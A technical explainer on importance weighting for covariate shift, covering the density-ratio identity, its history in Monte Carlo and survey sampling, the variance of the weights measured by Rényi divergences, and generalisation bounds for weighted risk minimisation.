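# Importance weighting under covariate shift and the limits set by its variance

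## Covariate shift and the idea of reweighting

Supervised machine learning fits a model to inputs paired with correct labels, then applies it to new inputs whose labels are unknown. The usual theory assumes that the old and new inputs come from the same probability distribution, but often they don't. For example, a hospital may train a diagnostic model on its current patients and then use it on a younger population. When the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same, statisticians call the change covariate shift ("covariate" is their word for an input variable). The standard correction is importance weighting, which weights each training example by the ratio of its input's frequency in use to its frequency in training. This correction is exact on average, but its variance can be high enough to make the corrected answer worse than the uncorrected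 one.

### Risk under two distributions

A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) puts a number on the disagreement between the prediction h(x) that a model h makes for an input x and the true label y. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of h is its expected loss, and an expectation needs a distribution. Write Q for the training distribution, which generated the n training examples, and P for the deployment distribution, which will generate the inputs the model meets in use. Their densities are q and p (plain probabilities, if the inputs are discrete). One model then has two risks:

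R_Q(h) = E_Q[ℓ(h(x), y)]

R_P(h) = E_P[ℓ(h(x), y)]

Under the 0/1 loss, R_Q(h) is the error rate on inputs like the training inputs, and R_P(h) is the error rate in deployment, which is the one users care about. A developer can directly compute only the empirical risk, the average loss over the training examples. As Kouw and Loog (2018) explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, this average is normally a good guide because, for independent draws from a single distribution, it converges to the true risk as n grows, by the law of large numbers. If P differs from Q, the average still converges, but to R_Q(h), and more data of the same kind will not bring it closer to R_P(h).

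Covariate shift is the case where the two distributions differ in one factor only. Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into the distribution of inputs and the distribution of labels given an input, so that q(x, y) = q(x) q(y|x), and likewise for p. The assumption is that

q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y|x) = p(y|x).

Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. For example, an epidemic can raise the share of sick patients without changing what a sick patient looks like. Under what Kouw and Loog call concept shift, the labelling itself changes, so the same input now has a different correct label. This happens when a new clinical guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension.

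The developer's choice of inputs x partly determines which of these descriptions fits a real case, because leaving out a variable can break the covariate shift assumption. Kouw and Loog mention a system that learns from older patients to treat certain blood pressure levels as normal, though the same levels would signal a health risk in someone younger. If x contains only blood pressure, the probability of disease given x differs between the two age groups, so the assumption is false. If x also includes age, the assumption may well hold, because a given pressure at a given age can carry the same risk in both groups, and only the mix of ages differs.

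### The weight and the identity

The importance weight of an input is the ratio of the two densities there:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

An input that is twice as common in deployment as in training has weight 2, and one that is half as common has weight 0.5. Now multiply the loss on each training example by its weight and take the expectation under Q. For discrete inputs and labels (with continuous ones, read the sums as integrals) the expectation written out in full is

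E_Q[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y)] = Σ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) q(x) q(y|x),

where the sum runs over every pair of x and y. Put p(x)/q(x) in place of w(x), and q(x) cancels:

= Σ p(x) ℓ(h(x), y) q(y|x).

The inputs now have their deployment frequencies, but the labels still follow the training rule. Covariate shift lets p(y|x) stand in for q(y|x):

= Σ p(x) p(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y) = R_P(h).

The weighted loss under Q therefore has the same expectation as the plain loss under P. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, go through the same steps with integrals. Since the average of n terms has the same expectation as one of them, the weighted average loss over a training sample,

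(1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(h(x_i), y_i),

is an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk: over many repetitions of the sampling, its mean is exactly R_P(h). No deployment labels went into it. Nothing in the algebra depends on the loss being a loss, either. Any function of x and y with a finite average under P would do, and putting the constant 1 in its place shows that the weights themselves average 1 under Q.

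The argument used three conditions. The first is that the distribution of labels given inputs is the same in training and deployment, which the last step relied on. If this fails, the weighted average estimates the model's risk on deployment inputs labeled as they were in training, and in general no choice of w(x) can correct that.

The second is that Q covers P, meaning that q(x) is positive wherever p(x) is. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) states this condition in measure-theoretic terms, as P being absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Without it, the sum under Q has no term for an input that Q never produces, so the estimate omits that input's share of the deployment risk. The condition is easy to overlook. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama,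 Krauledat and Müller (2007) require the ratio to be finite and known at the training inputs, but it is always finite there because q is positive wherever a training input fell. Coverage must also hold where no training input fell.

The third condition, that the weights are known, is needed to compute the average but not for the identity to hold. It is hard to meet. In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi supposes that a "Good Fairy of Covariate Shift Adaptation" has supplied w, because the weight function is itself a probability density (the density of P relative to Q, or Radon–Nikodym derivative). Estimating it is therefore as hard as estimating a density, which is very hard in high dimensions. Most of the theory also assumes known weights, because the method has difficulties even when the weights are perfect.

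### An example by hand

Suppose inputs come in two types. In training, 90% are type A and 10% are type B, while deployment is half and half. The weights are

w(A) = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.556 and w(B) = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

If a model errs on 4% of A inputs and 30% of B inputs, its error rate is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 6.6% under the training distribution and 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 17% in deployment. A developer who looks only at the plain average will underestimate the deployment error rate by a factor of about 2.6.

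Now let the developer have 1,000 labelled examples in just the expected proportions: 900 of type A with 36 errors among them, and 100 of type B with 30 errors. The plain average is 66/1,000. The weighted one is

(36 × 0.556 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = (20 + 150) / 1,000 = 0.17,

which is the deployment error rate, computed without a single deployment label. The weights also average 1, as they should: 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.

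The estimate is exact because the sample has exactly the expected composition. A real sample might hold 93 or 108 B inputs, with 26 or 35 errors, and the estimate would fall above or below 17%. Unbiasedness means only that these deviations average out over many samples. One more error on a B input moves the estimate by half a percentage point, nine times as far as one more error on an A input, so the accuracy of the estimate depends largely on the 100 examples of the rarer type.

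### Monte Carlo computation and survey sampling

The algebra of reweighting is older than machine learning. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, looked for its first appearance and found the classical formula in a June 1949 report by Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation. Kahn was one of a group of scientists who used Monte Carlo, the random simulation of particles, to estimate how much thick shields weaken neutrons and gamma rays. Hardly any particles get through a thick shield, so a simulation that draws from the true density uses nearly all its computation on particles that contribute nothing to the estimate. Kahn instead drew from a density that sends more particles into the regions that matter, and multiplied each result by the ratio of the true density to the substitute. This is the identity above, with an arbitrary function in place of the loss.

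Kahn's collaborator Gerald Goertzel wrote about the idea in the same month, calling it "quota sampling". By 1950 the two had switched to "importance sampling", a name Kahn credited to Goertzel. Kahn explained in a conference volume that the older name was misleading because statisticians already used it for something else. Andral also found a 1950 footnote in which J. H. Curtiss, another contributor to that volume, says W. Edwards Deming told him that survey experts in the social sciences had known the method for years, sometimes as "sampling with probability in proportion to size".

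According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history on Statistics Canada's website, Jerzy Neyman in 1934 dropped the requirement that every member of a population have the same chance of selection. In 1943, Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz developed the theory for selecting clusters of people with probability proportional to cluster size. Narain in 1951, and Horvitz and Thompson in 1952, then proposed the estimator that survey statisticians still use, which weights each observation in inverse proportion to its probability of inclusion. For example, a person who had a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten people.

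This is importance weighting up to a constant factor. Let s = 1 mark the inputs that made it into the training set. By Bayes' rule the density of the selected inputs is

q(x) = p(x) P(s = 1 | x) / P(s = 1),

and rearranging gives w(x) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x), a formula that Kimura and Hino take from work on sample selection bias. It holds as long as selection depends on the input alone and ignores the label, which is the covariate shift assumption again. The example above fits the formula. Suppose a collector meets equal numbers of A and B inputs, and keeps 90% of the first and 10% of the second. Half of all inputs survive, and the weights are 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1, as before.

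In these older uses, Kahn could choose his sampling density, and the survey statistician designs the sample or at least knows the design. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, list importance sampling among the techniques for reducing variance, and it does reduce variance when the density is well chosen. Under covariate shift, Q is whatever the data collection happened to produce, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. The identity still holds, but nobody chose Q to make the weighted average precise, which accounts for much of the trouble the method runs into in machine learning.

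### Weighted empirical risk minimisation

Shimodaira (2000) introduced the method to statistical learning in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, to which later authors trace the term "covariate shift". Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a parametric model, picks the parameters that maximize the sum of log p(y_i | x_i, θ) over the observations. Shimodaira multiplied each term by a weight. He showed that, when the model class does not contain the true relation between inputs and labels, the best weight for large samples is the density ratio p(x)/q(x). He derived this from the importance sampling identity and noted that survey statisticians already knew the resulting procedure as pseudo-maximum likelihood.

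The log-likelihood is one loss among many (with its sign reversed), and the same recipe works for the others. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation picks, from a class H of candidate models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. Weighted empirical risk minimisation picks

the h in H that minimises (1/n) Σ w(x_i) ℓ(h(x_i), y_i).

Weighting can change which model the developer in the A/B example chooses. A second candidate errs on 10% of A inputs and 12% of B inputs. On the 1,000 training examples it makes 90 + 12 = 102 errors against the first model's 66, so ordinary minimisation chooses the first model. The weighted averages are 17% for the first model and (90 × 0.556 + 12 × 5) / 1,000 = 11% for the second, so weighted minimisation chooses the second, which is better in deployment. If one model in the class were best on both types of input, the weights would not affect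 the choice. They matter when choosing a model means trading accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. Sugiyama and colleagues describe the weighted minimiser as consistent under covariate shift, meaning that as the sample grows it converges to the best model in the class for the deployment distribution, even if every model in the class is wrong. The unweighted minimiser generally is not consistent in this sense.

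The identity applies to a model fixed in advance. Once a developer has used the training examples to select h, the weighted average loss on those examples tends to underestimate its deployment risk, just as an unweighted average would without covariate shift. Sugiyama and colleagues addressed this with weighted cross-validation. In the leave-one-out form, the developer trains on all the examples but one, multiplies the loss on the omitted example by its weight, and averages the results over every choice of omitted example. The omitted example played no part in training, so the identity applies to each term, and the average is an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk of a model fitted to n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any loss, model or training method.

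Sugiyama and colleagues tested tenfold weighted cross-validation on a toy problem in which a straight line is fitted to a curve from 150 noisy points, with training inputs centred on 1 and deployment inputs centred on 2. Cross-validation had to choose how strongly the weights should count in the fit, from not at all to fully. Over 1,000 repetitions, the lines selected by ordinary cross-validation had a mean deployment error of 0.356, compared with 0.077 for weighted cross-validation and 0.069 for selection by the deployment error itself. The test was easy, with one input dimension and weights known exactly. Even so, full weighting was not always the best setting, and they warn that plain weighted minimisation, though consistent, "can be rather unstable" on samples of ordinary size.

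## The variance of the weights and the Rényi divergence

The instability that Sugiyama and colleagues warn of comes from uneven weights. If a few examples have most of the weight, the weighted average depends mainly on their labels, and another sample could produce a very different average. The weighted average is about as stable as an ordinary one when every weight is close to 1. The variance of w under the training distribution measures how uneven the weights are, and it depends only on P and Q.

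### The second moment of the weights

The weights average 1 under Q. To find the average of their squares, write one of the two factors w as p/q and cancel q:

E_Q[w(x)²] = Σ w(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · q(x) = Σ w(x) p(x) = E_P[w(x)].

The mean squared weight of a training input is therefore the mean weight of a deployment input. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, write d2(P||Q) for this number, the second moment of the weights. A variance is a second moment minus the square of the mean, so the variance of the weights is d2(P||Q) − 1. Written out, it is

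E_Q[(w(x) − 1)²] = Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / q(x),

which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence of P from Q. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same, and it has no upper limit.

Because q is in the denominator, a shortage of training inputs adds more to the variance than a surplus of the same size. In the example with types A and B, training has 40 percentage points too many A inputs and 40 too few B inputs. A contributes 0.4²/0.9 ≈ 0.18 and B contributes 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6, so the variance is 1.78 and the second moment is 2.78. Averaging the weights over deployment inputs also gives 2.78, since half of those inputs have weight 0.556 and half have weight 5.

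The identity requires Q to cover P. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) gives an example with two possible inputs that are equally common in deployment, only one of which ever occurs in training. Every training example then has weight 0.5, so the weights don't vary, and the average of w² under Q is 0.25. But half of the deployment inputs have an infinite weight, so E_P[w] is infinite, and by convention so is d2(P||Q). A developer who looked only at the training weights would see no sign of trouble except that they average 0.5 instead of 1.

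### The Rényi divergences and the largest weight

The second moment belongs to a family of measures that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced. For any positive order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

D_α(P||Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ p(x)^α q(x)^(1−α),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. Its exponential, d_α(P||Q), is easier to interpret. Since p^α q^(1−α) equals p times w^(α−1),

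d_α(P||Q) = (E_P[w(x)^(α−1)])^(1/(α−1)).

This is a generalised mean of the weights of deployment inputs, found by raising the weights to a power, averaging them, and undoing the power. At order 2 the power is 1, so the mean is the ordinary average, which is the second moment above. As α approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean, exp(E_P[log w]), where E_P[log w] is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. As α grows without bound, it approaches d_∞, the maximum of w. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, used this family of divergences to bound the deployment loss of models combined from several training distributions.

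A generalised mean never falls as its power rises, so

exp(KL) ≤ d2 ≤ largest weight.

For types A and B, exp(KL), d2 and the largest weight are 1.67, 2.78 and 5. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, and that, when the divergences are finite, they are equal at all orders only if P is Q restricted to some part of the input space. For example, if deployment consists of one tenth of the training distribution, the inputs in that tenth have weight 10, all others have weight 0, and all three numbers are 10. Otherwise the numbers differ, sometimes enormously. The variance can be large even when the KL divergence is small, and it can be small even when the largest weight is infinite.

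Some papers use base-2 logarithms and others natural logarithms, so the KL divergence between the A/B distributions may appear as 0.74 or 0.51. The exponentials d_α are the same under either convention, provided that the base of the power matches the base of the logarithm. Readers also have to check whether "Rényi divergence" in a formula means D2 or its exponential d2.

### The variance of the weighted loss

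A developer averages w times the loss, and the variance of that product depends on where the model makes its errors. The table gives this variance for five models on the A/B distributions, along with the standard error (the typical chance deviation) of the weighted average over 1,000 training examples.

| Error rate on A | Error rate on B | Deployment risk | Variance of weighted loss | Standard error, in percentage points |
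|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0% | 17% | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| 4% | 30% | 17% | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 0% | 34% | 17% | 0.82 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.78 | 4.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 2.25 | 4.7 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the variance of the weighted loss differs by a factor of more than 30. With 1,000 labelled examples from deployment, the standard error for a 17% error rate would be 1.2 percentage points. The standard error in the top row is smaller, even though it comes from training examples, because all of that model's errors fall on type A, which the training distribution over-represents. Kahn used the same effect in his shielding simulations.

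The model that is always wrong has a loss of 1 everywhere, so its weighted loss is just the weight, and its variance is exactly d2 − 1. This isn't the worst case. A model that is wrong on every B input and right on every A input has a higher variance, because its errors coincide with the large weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, the quantity that does give a ceiling is d2 itself. Cortes and colleagues show that

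R_P(h)² ≤ E_Q[w² ℓ²] ≤ d2(P||Q),

and subtracting R_P(h)² from the middle term gives the variance of the weighted loss. They also prove a version for models with low risk, in which the upper limit is d_(α+1)(P||Q) · R_P(h)^(1−1/α), for any α of at least 1. A higher α brings in a higher-order divergence, which is larger, but multiplies it by a higher power of the risk, which is smaller. For the model with error rates of 4% and 30%, the true value of E_Q[w² ℓ²] is 0.76. The plain limit is 2.78, and letting α go to infinity gives the largest weight times the risk, 5 × 0.17 = 0.85, which is much closer.

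A large weight can therefore be harmless either because the model has no loss on the inputs that carry it or because those inputs are rare enough in deployment. Since d2, the second moment of the weights, is the average of w under P, each region of the input space contributes its deployment probability times its average weight. Inputs of weight 1,000 add 0.001 to d2 if they make up one millionth of deployment, but 100 if they make up a tenth.

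For unbounded losses, such as squared error, a finite d2 does not guarantee that the estimate has finite variance. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, give an example in which the weights have a finite third moment under Q but an infinite fourth, and the function to be averaged over P is w². Both d2 and the average are finite, but the estimate has infinite variance. They conclude that no universal analysis of the method can rely on the second moment alone, although their own analysis centres on it.

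### Gaussian inputs with a shifted mean

Suppose that training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that deployment inputs have the same spread but a mean of δ. The ratio of the two densities is

w(x) = exp(δx − δ²/2).

This grows without limit as x moves in the direction of the shift, so the largest weight is infinite for any shift at all. To get the second moment, average w over the deployment distribution. The average of exp(δx) for a normal x with mean δ and standard deviation 1 is exp(3δ²/2), and therefore

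d2(P||Q) = exp(3δ²/2 − δ²/2) = exp(δ²).

The KL divergence is δ²/2. The value of d2 is small for modest shifts but rises very quickly for larger ones. It is 1.28 for a shift of half a standard deviation, 2.72 for a shift of one, 54.6 for two, and about 8,100 for three.

Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* uses a shift of 0.05 to argue that a theory which assumes bounded weights is nearly useless, since the weights are unbounded even though the two distributions are very similar by any reasonable standard. Here d2 is 1.0025, so the variance of the weights is 0.0025. An input must lie almost 14 standard deviations from the training mean before its weight reaches 2. The probability of that is below 10^−43 under either distribution, so in practice neither training nor deployment will produce an input with a huge weight.

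### Gaussian inputs with a different spread

Now let the means be equal and the standard deviations be σ_Q in training and σ_P in deployment. The second moment is the integral of p²/q, and apart from a constant the integrand is

exp(−x²/σ_P² + x²/(2σ_Q²)).

The integral is finite only if the negative term wins, which requires 2σ_Q² > σ_P². In other words, the training standard deviation must exceed 0.707 times the deployment one. Cortes and colleagues derive this condition, and Kouw and Loog have the same threshold in terms of variances: with a training variance of 1, the variance of the weights diverges once the deployment variance passes 2. When the condition holds, and s stands for the ratio σ_P/σ_Q, the closed form is

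d2(P||Q) = 1 / (s √(2 − s²)).

| Deployment spread ÷ training spread (s) | exp(KL) | d2 | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.10 | 7.09 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.04 | 1.11 | infinite |
| 1.4 | 1.15 | 3.57 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | infinite | infinite |

The measure is far from symmetric. A deployment distribution ten times narrower than training gives a second moment of about 7, while one only 1.5 times wider (s = 1.5) gives an infinite second moment. The KL divergence does not reflect this. As s increases from 1.4 to 1.5, its exponential rises from 1.15 to 1.25, while the second moment goes from 3.57 to infinity.

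When both the mean and the spread change, the general Gaussian formula in van Erven and Harremoës gives, at order 2,

d2(P||Q) = [1 / (s √(2 − s²))] · exp(δ² / (2 − s²)),

where δ is again the shift in training standard deviations. The two changes make each other worse. A shift of one standard deviation costs 2.72 when the spreads are equal, and a spread of 1.2 costs 1.11 when the means are equal. Together they cost 6.6, about twice the product, because the wider deployment distribution also puts more of its inputs far out on the side of the shift.

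### Many input variables

Real inputs have many coordinates. If these are independent under both distributions, the weight of an input is the product of one weight per coordinate, and the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations. So the second moments multiply:

d2(P||Q) = d2(P_1||Q_1) × d2(P_2||Q_2) × … × d2(P_d||Q_d).

The divergences D_α add up across independent coordinates. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian by half a standard deviation in a single coordinate gives exp(D_2) = exp(0.25) ≈ 1.28, which is hardly noticeable. The same shift in each of 10 coordinates gives exp(2.5) ≈ 12, and in each of 100 coordinates it gives exp(25) ≈ 7 × 10^10.

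The last number makes sense when we average the 100 coordinates of each input. This average has mean 0 for training inputs and 0.5 for deployment inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. The means are therefore five standard deviations apart, although the two distributions overlap heavily in every single coordinate. The median weight of a training input is exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. The mean weight is still 1, but only because of large weights on inputs so rare that a training set of ordinary size will contain few of them or none. Agapiou and colleagues consider the limit of infinitely many coordinates, where the average would be exactly 0 under the training distribution and exactly 0.5 under the deployment distribution. The training distribution would then no longer cover the deployment distribution, and the weights would not exist.

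Agapiou and colleagues caution against concluding that importance weighting always fails in high dimensions. Their exponential growth result assumes that all coordinates play a similar role, which is false in many applications. If only one coordinate out of 100 shifts by half a standard deviation, d2 is 1.28, the same as for that coordinate alone. If the first coordinate shifts by 0.5 standard deviations, the second by 0.25, the third by 0.167 and so on, d2 stays below 1.51 however many coordinates there are. For Gaussian inputs of equal spread, d2 depends only on the total squared shift across coordinates.

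Narrowing has a similar effect. Agapiou and colleagues show that in a fixed dimension the second moment grows only as a power of how tightly P concentrates. The Gaussian formula is consistent with this, giving about 7 when the deployment distribution is 10 times narrower in one coordinate and about 14 when it is 20 times narrower. Narrowing by a factor of 10 in each of 10 coordinates gives about 300 million.

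Using fewer or coarser inputs can lower d2. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that applying the same transformation to the inputs from both distributions cannot increase any Rényi divergence between them, a result called the data processing inequality. Dropping 90 of the 100 shifted coordinates lowers d2 from 7 × 10^10 to 12. But dropping a variable can break the covariate shift assumption, as leaving out age does in Kouw and Loog's blood pressure example. A developer can safely drop a variable only if the labels do not depend on it once the remaining variables are known, or if its distribution given those variables is the same in training and deployment.

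### Infinite variance

When d2 is infinite, the weighted average remains unbiased and still converges to R_P(h), because the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean. However, convergence can be much slower than when the variance is finite, in which case the central limit theorem applies and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The Gaussian case with equal means shows how this happens. Cortes and colleagues note that the most extreme of n inputs from a standard normal distribution lies near √(2 log n). Its weight is of order n^(1−1/s²), where s is again the deployment spread divided by the training spread. In an average over n examples, an error on this input contributes about n^(−1/s²), ignoring logarithmic factors. If s² is below 2, this shrinks faster than the ordinary sampling error of 1/√n and soon becomes negligible. If s² is above 2, it shrinks more slowly and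 determines the accuracy of the estimate. For s = 2, the error falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Cortes and colleagues use s = 10 as their warning example. The largest weight then grows as n^0.99, almost as fast as the sample size, and halving the error would take about 10^30 times as much data.

Importance weighting works poorly in this case, even though the two distributions share a centre and training inputs fall where deployment inputs are most dense. About 69% of the deployment inputs lie more than 4 training standard deviations from the centre, and a training sample of 10,000 has less than an even chance of containing any input that far out. When it contains none, the weights add up to only about a third of what they should, and the weighted average is usually much too low. In the rare samples that do contain an extreme input, the estimate can jump far above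 the truth. The estimate is correct on average over all samples, but hardly any single sample gives a value near the truth.

Kouw and Loog write that once the variance diverges, one example will very probably receive a very large weight and the rest almost none, so the classifier learns from that example alone. This describes s = 10 fairly well but is too strong just past the threshold. At s = 1.5 and n = 1,000, the largest weight accounts for a few per cent of the total. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the largest weight's share of the total tends to zero as the sample grows, whether or not the second moment is finite. When it is infinite, the effective sample size (the number of unweighted examples that would be about as precise) can grow more slowly than n, but it need not stop growing.

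Cortes and colleagues ran an experiment on both sides of the threshold. They drew training and deployment inputs in two dimensions from different mixtures of Gaussians, and selected a linear classifier by weighted empirical risk minimisation. When the training spread was 0.75 times the deployment spread, just above the critical 0.707, the error fell quickly as the training set grew. When the ratio was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples and varied widely over the 40 runs. Two ratios so far apart can't show an abrupt change at 0.707, and the growth rates above suggest that performance declines gradually as the ratio falls.

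An infinite second moment can be nearly harmless. van Erven and Harremoës mention a standard normal Q and a P with density exp(−2|x|), for which every Rényi divergence of order above 1 is infinite although the KL divergence is only 0.17. P has a smaller variance than Q (0.5 against 1), and the second moment of the weights is infinite only because P's tails thin out more slowly than Q's. Inputs within 4 units of the centre contribute 1.36 to the second moment. The infinite remainder comes from inputs farther out, which make up 0.03% of deployment. If the loss is between 0 and 1, a developer could give all of those inputs a weight of zero and underestimate the deployment risk by at most 0.03 percentage points.

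## Learning bounds for reweighted training

The variance of the weights determines how far the weighted average loss typically strays from the deployment risk of one fixed model. Training needs a stronger guarantee, because weighted minimisation selects the model with the lowest weighted average, which may be low only by luck. A generalisation bound limits the error for every candidate model at once, at a finite n and with a stated level of confidence. Cortes and colleagues proved a series of these bounds for importance weighting in 2010, after noticing that the method sometimes failed in practice. Their bounds apply to losses between 0 and 1. Below, R̂_w(h) is the weighted average loss of a model h over the n training examples, δ is the probability that a bound fails, and the margin is the amount by which the true risk may exceed R̂_w(h).

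### Bounded weights

Take a single model h, fixed in advance, and suppose that the largest weight M is finite. Each weighted loss then lies between 0 and M. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent quantities in that range differs from its mean by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²/M²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the first bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

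|R_P(h) − R̂_w(h)| ≤ M √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).

In the example with types A and B, the largest weight M is 5. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.21 for 1,000 training examples and 0.043 for 1,000 labelled examples from deployment. Because the margin is proportional to M, matching the deployment sample's margin would take M² = 25 times as many training examples.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the weighted losses. A quantity between 0 and M can have a variance as high as M²/4, and the inequality allows for that worst case. Importance weights can't vary so much when M is large, because their second moment d2 is at most M. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² into account:

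Pr[R_P(h) − R̂_w(h) > ε] ≤ exp(−nε² / (2σ² + 2Mε/3)).

Cortes and colleagues put d2 in place of σ², solve for ε and simplify. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_P(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 d2 log(1/δ)/n).

The largest weight now appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. The term that shrinks as 1/√n, which dominates in large samples, depends on d2. For the A/B example with 1,000 training examples, the two terms are 0.010 and 0.129, which add up to a margin of 0.14. The one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 0.19.

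The difference is much greater when the heavy inputs are rare. Suppose one millionth of deployment inputs have weight 1,000 and the rest have weights close to 1. Then M = 1,000 and d2 = 1.001. With 100,000 training examples, the Hoeffding margin is 3.9, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1, and the Bernstein margin is 0.028. The largest weight still matters, since the M term contributes 0.020 of that 0.028. The d2 term exceeds the M term only after about 670,000 examples.

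Another version of the theorem gives a tighter bound for models with low risk. It replaces d2 under the square root with d_(α+1) · R_P(h)^(1−1/α) − R_P(h)², for any α of at least 1. The unknown risk R_P(h) then appears on both sides of the inequality, so the developer has to solve for it. For a model with a weighted error of 17% on 1,000 training examples from the A/B distributions, the simple version puts the deployment risk below 31%. As α goes to infinity, the replacement becomes 5 R_P(h) − R_P(h)², and the bound falls to 27%.

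### A finite set of hypotheses

Learning theorists call a candidate model a hypothesis. If the class H contains a finite number |H| of them, the probability that at least one of |H| bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. Allowing each hypothesis a failure probability of δ/|H| keeps the total below δ, and turns log(1/δ) into log|H| + log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

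R_P(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M (log|H| + log(1/δ))/(3n) + √(2 d2 (log|H| + log(1/δ))/n).

With n = 10,000, 1,000 hypotheses and 95% confidence, log|H| + log(1/δ) is 6.91 + 3.00 = 9.90. For the A/B distributions, the two terms are 0.003 and 0.074, which give a margin of about 0.08. With 10,000 labelled deployment examples instead, the margin would be 0.045. Increasing the class to a million hypotheses would raise the weighted margin only from 0.08 to 0.10.

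The bound covers every hypothesis, including the one that training selects. The selected hypothesis has a weighted average no higher than that of the best hypothesis in the class. Its risk can therefore exceed the best risk by at most the bound's margin for the selected hypothesis plus the amount by which the best hypothesis's weighted average may exceed its risk. In this example, splitting the 5% failure probability equally between these two errors limits the excess risk to 0.13.

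If type B makes up only 0.1% of the training data and deployment is still half and half, the weight of a B input rises to 500 and d2 to about 250. The two terms become 0.33 and 0.70, for a margin of 1.03. Risk cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds whatever the data are and gives the developer no information.

The bound is pessimistic here, but weighted minimisation can still select a hypothesis whose weighted error is far below its risk. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten B inputs, although half of the deployment inputs are of type B. If all 1,000 hypotheses are correct on every A input and label B inputs independently at random, with a 50% chance of being correct on each, then each hypothesis has a risk of 25%. When the sample contains exactly ten B inputs, the probability that at least one hypothesis labels all ten correctly is 62%. That hypothesis would have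 a weighted error of zero, 25 percentage points below its risk, and weighted minimisation would select it.

Cortes and colleagues also mention von Neumann's rejection sampling as an alternative to weighting when M is finite. The developer keeps each training example with probability w(x)/M and discards the rest. The kept examples follow the deployment distribution exactly and need no weights, but on average only one in M is kept. In the original A/B example, the developer would keep all 1,000 B inputs and about 1,000 of the 9,000 A inputs. The finite-set margin is 0.10 for these 2,000 examples, compared with 0.08 for all 10,000 with weights. The main term contains M for rejection sampling and d2 for weighting, and d2 is usually smaller.

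All these margins assume that the weights are correct. Suppose the developer believes that B inputs make up 8% of the training data, but the true share is 10%. The weights would then be 0.54 for A and 6.25 for B, instead of 0.556 and 5. For the model that errs on 4% of A inputs and 30% of B inputs, the weighted average would converge to 20.7%, although the deployment risk is 17%. With a million examples, the calculated margin would be below one percentage point, but the estimate would be off by about 3.7 points. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the theory still assumes that the density ratio is either bounded or, if unbounded, known exactly.

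### A lower bound on the error of the estimates

The dependence on d2 is not just a by-product of the proof. Cortes and colleagues suppose that M is finite, that n is at least M²/(d2 − 1), and that H contains a hypothesis whose loss is 1 on every input. They then show that, with probability at least 2/41² (about 0.0012), the weighted average of some hypothesis in H misses its risk by at least

√((d2 − 1) / (4n)).

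For the A/B distributions, the condition on n requires only 15 examples. With 10,000 examples, the lower limit is 0.007 and the upper limit for 1,000 hypotheses is 0.08, about twelve times as large. Both limits shrink as 1/√n and, when d2 is large, grow in proportion to √d2.

The lower bound relies on the always-wrong hypothesis, whose weighted loss has variance d2 − 1. The average of this loss over n examples has standard deviation √((d2 − 1)/n), twice the error in the bound. By the central limit theorem, an error of at least half a standard deviation occurs about 62% of the time in large samples. The constant 0.0012 is therefore very conservative, but it holds for every n that meets the condition.

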